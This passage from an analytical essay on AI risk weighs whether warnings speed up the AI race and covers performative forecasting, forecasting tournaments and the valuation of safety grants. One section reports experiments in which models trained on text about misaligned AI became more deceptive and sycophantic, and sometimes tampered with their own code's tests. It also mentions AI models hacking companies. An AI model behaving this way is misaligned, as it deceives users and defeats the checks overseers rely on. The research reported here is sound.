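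It does suggest that people should worry about publicity that shows how to succeed, because risk generally rises with decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to build one first.

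Emery-Xu and colleagues also give examples of how information about a rival can affect a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to its own 40. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and the missile build-up was partly a contest to have more missiles rather than a race to invent something.

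Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about secrecy, because their firms can pace each other only if they can see each other's progress. States in Emery-Xu's model choose their precautions once and can't respond to a rival's restraint. Openness is therefore more useful when developers can act on what they learn, for example through an agreement that each will slow down if the others do.

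### Did warnings create the leading labs?

The best evidence that warnings can speed up the race comes from the history of the AI companies. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superhuman AI could kill everyone, had helped start that conference. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first large backers.

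In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the 2015 email supports his claim about OpenAI.

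Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he hoped a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry. He says such a company has more influence when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The founders believed the warnings and concluded that they should build AI themselves. In Gan's model, a fourth lab gives the others more reason to hurry. If the prize stays the same share of the industry's value, a month must be worth 12.3%, up from 8.3%, to persuade a lab to accept more delay.

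The counterargument is that these companies, or others like them, would have appeared anyway. Google started its Brain research project in 2011 and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, both for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which showed large technology companies what the method could do. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone would very probably have built powerful chatbots even without warnings about extinction.

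They might have done it later, though. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but didn't release it to the public until afterwards. The warnings therefore probably made the race start earlier, but nobody has a good estimate of how much earlier.

The warnings also affected who runs the leading companies. Executives who had gone into AI without worrying about catastrophe might have been less willing to support a slowdown later. If the warnings are to blame for the founding of these companies, they also deserve some credit for whatever caution the founders show. Amodei goes much further and claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. One of his reasons is that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take more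 interest in the practice. This mechanism is believable, but he has an obvious interest in the conclusion and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

### Talking about a race

Governments can respond the same way founders do. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists. It makes governments feel insecure, leaves less room for careful discussion of safety and may start the race it describes. They recommended describing AI as a shared project for the common good. Their argument is conceptual, and they didn't measure how officials respond to either description.

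The rhetoric has since become much stronger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, American officials could provoke the competition they fear.

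People who warn about AI often use race rhetoric themselves. Semafor summarises Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) as urging democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. A government that wants to go faster can quote the first half of that advice. Amodei also complains that some of the least sensible people dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and says that a backlash was inevitable. A careless warning can thus make later warnings less effective, even if it doesn't directly speed up any developer.

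### The calls to slow down in 2026

The warnings of 2023 changed what politicians said more than what developers did. That year the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how the president of the European Commission repeated the Center's warning to the European Parliament. The Center also helped draft a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

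Bareis and colleagues add that people who make alarming claims gain attention, political power and venture capital by doing so. The way the labs were founded makes this plausible. But the study reviews the arguments in 81 academic papers, so it can't show how much money the warnings attracted.

In September 2026 the warnings came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. A few days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

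Amodei would probably have reached his view without any public campaign. He bases it on AI's drastically faster progress since about the summer and on the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. He could see the faster progress from inside his own company. He also writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Coxon's resignation may have affected when he published, but he had been moving in this direction for months. In June he had proposed mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would revive accusations that he was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

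His essay probably had more effect on his rivals. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI probably would not have made that promise in the same week without the essay. But the promise only helps outsiders check what a company is doing, and doesn't slow the company down. OpenAI did pause some training two weeks later, though by then it had other reasons, including its new model's skill at hacking.

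The open letter's signers were presumably worried already, so its effect depends on how the government responds. The White House has since taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, a modest move in the direction the signers wanted, but nobody has shown that the letter caused it.

### What the White House accord leaves out

Trump's first reaction was to blame "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company is supposed to have:

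- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish their audit results or limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. His model can't predict how well the audits would work.

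Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. The administration seems to have absorbed the message that AI is powerful at least as well as the message that it is dangerous.

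The government would probably have announced some voluntary measures even without Amodei's essay, since it had finished voluntary hacking tests in August. The accord may include outside evaluators because of the essay, since the first step of his plan was similar. The accord doesn't include his main request, a slower pace.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to a November article in Reason. The bill probably wouldn't exist without years of publicity about the danger. But it has not become law, so for now it reduces the risk only if it makes milder limits more likely.

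The public is receptive to such limits. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data reports that 73% of respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, these polls don't show how much of the concern comes from warnings, because people had also been reading about AI systems that hacked companies. Researchers could test the effect of a warning by showing it to a random half of respondents and comparing the two groups' answers.

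### How much acceleration would cancel the benefit?

Publicity can be worthwhile even if it rarely leads to a binding limit, because such a limit could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's 75% scenario, the common research rule that is best for the labs lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6%. A campaign that raised the chance of such a rule by 2 percentage points would lower the risk by about 1.4 points. At the exchange rate from the same scenario, the campaign would still do net harm if it sped up all the labs by more than 20 days. In the 25% scenario, the campaign would lower the risk by 0.4 points, and it would do net harm if it sped up all the labs by more than 10 days.

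A warning could plausibly have caused that much acceleration in 2010 or 2015, when few investors took human-level AI seriously and a single new company could change the field. The exchange rate covers only the takeoff period, so we can't use it to estimate the harm from that earlier acceleration. Such a large effect is much less plausible today, when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. They already believe most of what they would read about the potential rewards in another essay on superintelligence, while many voters and legislators are still deciding how seriously to take the danger. New publicity is therefore more likely to slow the race than the early warnings were. The main exception is a message about a rival, such as the claim that China is about to win, because governments can still respond by going faster.

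### Do warnings change the models themselves?

Warnings about AI also end up in the training data of language models. Developers train these models to predict huge amounts of text, including stories and essays in which AI systems deceive or attack people. A model that has learned how AI characters usually behave might then behave that way when someone addresses it as an AI.

Tice and colleagues tested how training on text about AI affects a model's behavior in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then gave them scenarios with a choice between a well-behaved and a misaligned action. Additional documents about misaligned AI made the models choose the misaligned action more often. Additional documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank but didn't disappear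 after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), looked at a narrower fault, reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Hu and colleagues generated documents that described Anthropic's model, Claude, as prone to it. Models trained on these documents became somewhat more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and they occasionally tampered with the tests for their own code. Further training like that of a commercial model removed the most serious behaviour, although subtler effects may have remained.

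These experiments are the best evidence in this debate because the researchers controlled the models' training data. But Tice's models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the experiments used concentrated sets of documents, whereas one more published warning would be a tiny part of a training set. Developers can also filter out such warnings or add examples of AI behaving well, which would be much easier than persuading everyone else to stop discussing the danger.

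The evidence for the different kinds of message compares as follows:

| Message | Who hears it | Likely response | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Voters and legislators | Slows the race if it leads to binding limits | Weak: bills and public concern, but no limit on speed so far |
| Superhuman AI is possible, and careful people should build it first | Founders and investors | Speeds it up, mostly while the idea is new | Moderate for direction, from founders' own words; very weak for size |
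| A rival country is about to win | Governments | Speeds it up | Moderate: historical cases and current rhetoric |
| Competitors are close together | Developers and governments | Speeds it up if a small lead decides the race | Weak: mainly a model |
| Competitors are far apart | Developers and governments | Allows more caution | Weak: mainly a model |
| We will accept outside checks, and so should you | Rival developers | Makes an agreement to slow down easier | Moderate for promises of access; weak for speed |
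| AI systems deceive and attack people | Models in training | Slightly more misaligned behaviour, which developers can counteract | Good for small models; weak for leading ones |

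## Can you forecast a risk that responds to the forecast?

Publishing a forecast of catastrophe can change the probability of catastrophe, because people may respond to the warning by slowing down or speeding up AI development. Researchers call such forecasts performative, and they can be wrong simply because someone published them. This matters to funders because every estimate of what safety work achieves starts from a forecast of the risk, and it is often unclear whether the forecaster has already allowed for people's responses.

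### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. He thinks most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

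He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and forecasters often confuse predicting a disaster with warning of what will happen unless somebody acts. The confusion may even be useful. People who know that somebody will act aren't very frightened by a warning about what happens if nobody does. An unconditional prediction of disaster frightens them more, so it is more likely to prompt the action that proves it wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the same dilemma in climate science, where researchers worry that a forecast which allows for future climate policies will weaken support for them.

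A commenter on Schubert's post listed disasters that people did sleepwalk into. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while it was still fighting Britain. The Titanic's crew had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats but left many places empty. Traders before the 2008 financial crisis trusted the authorities to prevent recessions. Schubert answered that he had claimed only that people sleepwalk into disaster less often than forecasters expect. Testing that claim would take a representative sample of predicted disasters, which is hard to collect and could not include any that left no survivors to record them.

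He later wrote that people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if it arrives too fast, is hard to observe, or seems less pressing than other concerns. He also listed conflict, free-riding, and problems that are technically harder than people thought. AI could meet most of these conditions, since developers are racing and a dangerous system might hide its behaviour. Companies and politicians did respond quickly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but that failure was visible and had already ended. Sleepwalk bias is therefore only a weak reason to lower an estimate of AI risk.

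### A forecast that stays true after people hear it

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people's reactions to them can make them false. In the standard example, a forecaster predicts a glut of wheat, farmers plant less, and the glut never comes. The forecaster could instead try to publish a number that already allows for the farmers' reaction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that under certain conditions such a number always exists, and Herbert Simon applied the proof to elections in the same year.

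Suppose that announcing a probability q of catastrophe makes the true probability

0.30 − 0.25q

If a forecaster ignores the response and announces 30%, the risk falls to 22.5%. A self-consistent forecast, or fixed point, equals the risk it produces. If q is the forecast, then q = 0.30 − 0.25q, which gives 24%.

A forecaster could also reach 24% by repeated correction, announcing at each step the risk that the previous announcement produced. This doesn't always work. If the true probability is instead 0.60 − 1.5q (or zero where that is negative), the self-consistent forecast is still 24%, but the corrections never settle there:

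| Announcement | Risk = 0.30 − 0.25q | Risk = 0.60 − 1.5q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 15% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 23.9% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 54.4% |
| 6 | 24.0% | 0% |
| 7 | 24.0% | 60% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 0% |

Each correction multiplies the error by the slope of the response. A slope of −0.25 cuts the error to a quarter each time. If the slope is steeper than −1, the error grows, and in this example the forecaster ends up alternating between 0% and 60%. Moving only halfway towards the new figure each time would make the forecasts settle in this case.

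Nobody can observe the true probability of a one-time catastrophe after each announcement, so the forecaster has to estimate the response in advance and solve for q. If they believe the slope is −0.25 when it is really −0.5, they will announce 24% and the risk will be 18%.

*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) examines the conditions behind the 1954 proof. The predicted quantity must have upper and lower limits, which a probability always has. The reaction must be continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. The forecaster must also be able to say what the reaction would be.

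The risk does not vary continuously with the forecast if a government acts only when the forecast reaches a threshold. Suppose the risk is 30% without action and 5% with it, and the government acts if the forecast is at least 20%. Any forecast below 20% leaves the risk at 30%, and any forecast of 20% or more cuts it to 5%, so no forecast matches the risk that results from it.

A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold for action is, oddly, better off. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%, announcing a risk of about 19% gives a 44% chance of action, which makes the overall risk about 19% too. Because the forecaster is averaging over the possible thresholds, the overall risk falls gradually as the announced risk rises, instead of dropping suddenly at one point.

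When the threshold is known, the forecaster can choose the announcement at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can always be calibrated, meaning that they match outcomes on average, even when the response changes abruptly. In the example, the forecaster could announce 20% four times in ten and just under 20% the other six. The risk would average 20%, as announced, but it would be either 5% or 30% on each occasion. Perdomo shows that, more generally, calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

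Harel thinks continuity often fails in practice, partly because people round numbers. This matters little when the risk responds only slightly to the forecast. If our forecaster rounds 24% up to 25%, the risk becomes 23.75%, which is 1.25 percentage points below the forecast.

Harel's point about creative reactions is more serious. He imagines a physicist who correctly says that no existing technology can stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth in 100 days. An engineer hears the forecast and invents one that can. Harel concludes that a true forecast is impossible when people can react in ways nobody could foresee. This seems too strong for forecasts that give probabilities, since a forecaster can assign some chance to an invention they can't describe. But they will have little evidence about how large that chance is, and AI safety research is largely an attempt to make such inventions.

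### The best-scoring forecast may be dishonest

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended these ideas to machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank's software predicts that a borrower may default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A forecast is stable if the outcomes it produces give the forecaster no reason to change it, as with 24% in the worked case. It is optimal if it has the smallest expected error after accounting for its own effect on the outcome. A stable forecast may not be optimal, because a different forecast could reduce the error by making the outcome easier to predict.

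A common measure of forecast error is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the worked case, announcing 24% gives an expected score of 0.182. Announcing 28.3% lowers the risk to 22.9%, so the forecast is too high, but the expected score improves to 0.180. Exaggerating the risk pushes it further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict, and this improves the score slightly more than the forecast's inaccuracy worsens it.

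| What the forecaster wants | Announcement | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest | 24% | 24% |
| The best expected Brier score | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| The lowest risk | 100% | 5% |

The last row holds only while people believe the forecaster. Once they notice the exaggeration, they will discount it, and the formula for the response will change.

Perdomo and colleagues also found a general condition under which repeated correction converges on a stable forecast:

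ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far outcomes shift when the forecast changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For a single probability and squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, the same limit as before. A weak response also keeps the stable and optimal forecasts close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that in general a stable forecast can be far from optimal.

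Paying forecasters by results can be a problem when their forecasts affect the outcome. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, as long as their reports don't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines cases where reports do affect it. For any scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in the ordinary case, there are some ways the outcome could respond to the forecast that would keep the only self-consistent forecast from getting the best expected score.

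In the worked case, the dishonest forecast lowers the risk. But if the response were 0.90 − 0.25q, the honest forecast would be 72% and the best-scoring one 68.3%, and publishing the best-scoring one would raise the risk to 72.9%. The scoring rule rewards the forecaster for making the outcome easier to predict, whether or not that outcome is good. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the size of the error in the best-scoring forecast equals the steepness of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%, so the error tends to be larger when people respond more strongly. This formula doesn't apply if the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%.

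These errors needn't be small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random responses to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of five numbers. Real responses could be weaker or stronger than the random ones.

Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, so a question may have several honest answers. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, so the score doesn't favor the one that probably saves the bank. Talk of a race between countries could also be self-fulfilling.

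For yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but only if the rewards for accuracy vary greatly. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. A prediction market with many small traders does better because none of them can profitably steer the outcome by moving the price.

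*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring forecasters on an estimate of the gap between their forecast and the true probability. An unbiased estimate of the squared gap needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and a catastrophe that can happen only once can't provide them. Nobody could pay forecasters after an extinction, either. For AI risk, scoring rules are therefore mainly useful for nearer and milder events, such as whether a company will delay a model.

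### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by giving one probability of catastrophe if governments act and another if they don't. The probability without action serves as the warning, and it stays correct even if the warning persuades governments to act. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* adds that conditional forecasts might explain some of the wide disagreement about AI, because people may be assuming different amounts of regulation and safety work without saying so.

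Boeken and colleagues illustrate the advantage with Covid-19. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. Then no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can predict many infections without distancing and few with it, and be right whatever the policymakers do.

A forecast can change the risk it predicts. Conditioning the forecast on an action is guaranteed to solve this problem only if the forecast affects the outcome through that action alone, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. AI risk may not meet either condition. A forecast about a treaty could inspire somebody to found a new AI company, whether or not the treaty is signed. Governments are also more likely to act when the situation already looks bad, which makes a conditional forecast a poor guide to what the action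 would achieve.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that advanced AI is easy to control and a 20% chance that it is hard. A pause in development would halve the risk in either case. Governments see some of the evidence, so they pause 5% of the time if control is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard:

| | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if control is easy | 1% | 2% |
| Risk if control is hard | 20% | 40% |
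| Correct conditional forecast | 16.2% | 3.9% |
| Risk if governments chose without seeing any evidence | 4.8% | 9.6% |

The pause halves the risk, but the conditional forecasts make it appear to quadruple the risk. Most pauses happen in worlds where AI is hard to control, so learning that governments have paused is evidence that the risk is high. A funder who used the third row to value a campaign for a pause would wrongly conclude that the campaign increases the risk.

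One remedy is for forecasters to condition on the evidence as well, by estimating the risk with and without a pause after the same test results. They then compare similar worlds, but they need to know which evidence the government will react to. Adversarial risk analysis avoids confusing a defence's effect with the defender's reasons for choosing it, because it predicts the response to each defence whatever those reasons are.

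### Decision markets and lotteries

In a decision market, people bet on what will happen under each option. The decision-maker looks at the prices, picks an option, and cancels the bets on the others. Real governments would also use evidence that the traders don't have. For example, a secret warning could tip a government towards a pause, and the pause would then be a sign of danger. It would not carry this extra information if prices alone determined the choice.

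Cancelled bets create another problem, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified in 2010. Suppose an expert believes that one plan has a 40% chance of causing an accident and another has a 95% chance. If the expert says so, the decision-maker picks the safer plan, and the expert's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the expert instead claims that the safer plan has a 99% chance, the decision-maker picks the dangerous one, and the expert's expected score improves to 0.0475. The safer plan is never tried, so nobody finds out that the claim about it was false.

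Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random. Every option then has some chance of being tested, and the decision-maker can multiply the rewards for bets on unlikely options. If an option has a 5% chance, for example, bets on it pay 20 times as much if it is chosen. An expert can then no longer gain by steering the decision towards predictable outcomes.

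Randomising also removes the misleading link between the action and the state of the world. If bets in the pause example counted only when the lottery made the choice, correct prices would be 4.8% with a pause and 9.6% without one. But the decision-maker must be prepared to carry out an option that looks worse. Governments are unlikely to draw lots over whether to pause AI, but a regulator could randomly choose which models get an extra audit and let people bet on how many incidents follow. The result would show only how audits affect ordinary incidents, which may be little help in predicting their effect on catastrophes.

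### What sceptics and worriers have learned from each other

Another approach is to have people who disagree debate each other and see whether their views converge. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such exercise between June and October 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. According to Longterm Wiki, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and debate hardly brought the groups closer.

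The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024). The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Neither group moved much towards the other.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. If they were right, even several years of evidence will leave most of the dispute unsettled.

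The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% in the worried group. This measure was broader, covering a large fall in population or very low wellbeing as well as extinction. The careers charity 80,000 Hours highlighted the sceptics' long-term concern in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and a slower danger leaves people more time to respond.

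Such stubbornness isn't unusual. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned under what conditions each side's theory held, which is useful even if nobody changes their mind.

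By mid-2025 the institute could score the 2022 tournament on 38 short-term questions. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but both had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI models actually achieved:

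| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These results should make us trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. The results are weaker evidence about the risk, which also depends on whether capable systems are dangerous and on what people do about them. A forecaster who was badly wrong about mathematics scores could still be right that governments would step in before a catastrophe.

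A funder can't tell from the 20% and 0.12% estimates how much of the difference comes from expectations about people's responses. A sceptic might think that AI is harmless, or that it is dangerous but people will control it, and safety work is worth far more in the second case. The institute could separate these views by asking both groups how high the risk would be under specified policies and levels of safety spending, and how likely each of these is. In November 2025 it launched a standing panel of AI experts, announced in *Introducing LEAP*. Asking the panel these questions repeatedly would also show whether its members lower their forecasts after governments act, as they should if they had not already expected that response.

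## How do you put the responses into the estimate?

To include other people's responses, an estimator starts with the fixed-behaviour effect and corrects it for one kind of response at a time. Suppose a foundation spends $120 million on a monitoring tool that catches dangerous behaviour in AI agents, and gives the tool to every developer. If nobody changed what they did, it would lower the probability of catastrophe by one basis point. The corrected figure is

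net effect = g(1 − c)(1 − o) − a × v

Here g is the fixed-behaviour effect, c is the share of that effect lost to crowding out, o is the offset share, a is the number of hours by which the programme speeds up all the leading labs, and v is the risk that each of those hours adds. Until now the offset share has covered every response. In this formula it applies only to the gain that remains after crowding out, and it excludes acceleration, which the last term covers.

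British officials have long used a similar formula to estimate how many homes or jobs a public project really adds. In an example from the Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a business-support scheme creates 500 jobs before corrections. About 10% go to people from outside the area, half of the rest displace other local jobs, and the new workers' spending adds 15%, which leaves 259. The same corrections reduce the 80 jobs that would have appeared anyway to 41, so the net gain is 218. The government has since withdrawn the guide as out of date, but one of its warnings applies here too. Multiplying the corrections together assumes that each one affects everything that is left equally, which isn't always true.

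### Who responds, to what, and how fast?

Before choosing any numbers, the estimator should list who could respond to the programme. For the monitoring tool, the list might start like this:

| Who responds | What they notice | What they might do | How fast | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers planning their own monitoring | The announcement of the grant | Cancel their project | Weeks | c |
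| Other funders | The same announcement | Fund something else | The next grant round | c |
| A developer withholding a model | Tests showing that the tool works | Release the model | Under three months, judging by Claude Fable 5 | o |
| Rival labs | That release | Hurry their own | Months | o |
| Companies that sell AI agents | Fewer expensive mistakes | Sell more agents and buy more computing power | A year or more | a |
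| Legislators | Proof that monitoring is affordable | Require it | Years | o (lowers it) |

Apart from the Fable 5 figure, the speeds are guesses. The second column matters because people can respond to a signal even when the safety gain never arrives. Suppose developers cancel monitoring that lowers the risk by 0.4 basis points as soon as they hear about the grant, and then the tool fails. The programme has raised the risk by 0.4 basis points, but the formula gives no effect because g is zero. If the tool has a 20% chance of failing, the average gain after crowding out is 0.40 basis points rather than the 0.48 that the formula implies.

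Slow responses leave more of the gain in place. How much more depends on the share of the danger that passes before people respond, which can be much smaller than the share of time. In Gan's 18-month takeoff period, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Suppose the tool removes the same fraction of the danger throughout, and developers take 15 months to start offsetting it. Those 15 months are five-sixths of the period but contain only a quarter of the danger, so an offset share of 0.3 falls only to about 0.23. Similarly, for crowding out, if a developer would have built an identical tool 15 months later, the donation adds only a quarter of the gain, and c is 0.75.

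### Working through the programme

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) corrects for crowding out in valuing grants to a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell thinks that if it didn't fund the programme, there is a 20% chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo that one of the two largest malaria funders would. If GiveWell does fund it, the other funder can spend that money on something else, and GiveWell values one of those funders' alternative spending at about 14% of the malaria programme. On these figures a grant keeps 83% of its value in Sokoto (1 − 0.2 × 0.86) and 44% in Togo.

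When a reader asked where such probabilities come from, a GiveWell employee replied that they are "necessarily subjective guesses". There is some evidence behind them, however, because GiveWell has occasionally checked whether others funded programmes that it had turned down. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) notes that other funders paid for some of the distributions that the charity AMF had considered but not funded. An AI safety funder could, with little effort, check how many of its rejected applications were funded by others. That share would probably underestimate the chance that others would have funded the applications it accepted, because other funders are more likely to want those.

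Suppose developers would have paid for 40% of the work on the monitoring tool anyway. Crowding out reduces the gain from 1 basis point to 0.6. An offset share of 0.3, the middle of the range in Gan's model, reduces it further to 0.42. Together, these adjustments raise the cost per basis point from $120 million to $286 million, before accounting for any acceleration.

At the exchange rates worked out earlier, each hour of acceleration during the takeoff period adds 0.28 basis points of risk in the 75% scenario and 0.18 in the 25% scenario. About 1.5 hours would therefore cancel the remaining gain in the first scenario, and 2.4 hours in the second. That is very little time for a programme of this size. The developers save $48 million by cancelling their own monitoring. By the earlier calculation for freed safety money, that would buy 42 minutes of progress, which is probably too high. Suppose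 that the freed money and the tool's commercial benefits together speed up the labs by half an hour:

| | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-behaviour effect | 1.00 basis point | 1.00 basis point |
| After crowding out of 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After an offset share of 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| After half an hour of acceleration | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Price per basis point | about $430 million | about $360 million |

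The displaced money does harm in this example, whereas in GiveWell's estimates it still does some good. Copying GiveWell's method without changing the sign would therefore overstate the programme's value.

### Counting the same thing twice

The three corrections are easy to confuse. If the tool leads a developer to release a model two months sooner, that response could count towards the offset share (o) or acceleration (a), but not both. A workable rule is to put a response under o if the developer makes it because the danger has fallen, and under a if the programme would speed up research even without anyone noticing that anything was safer.

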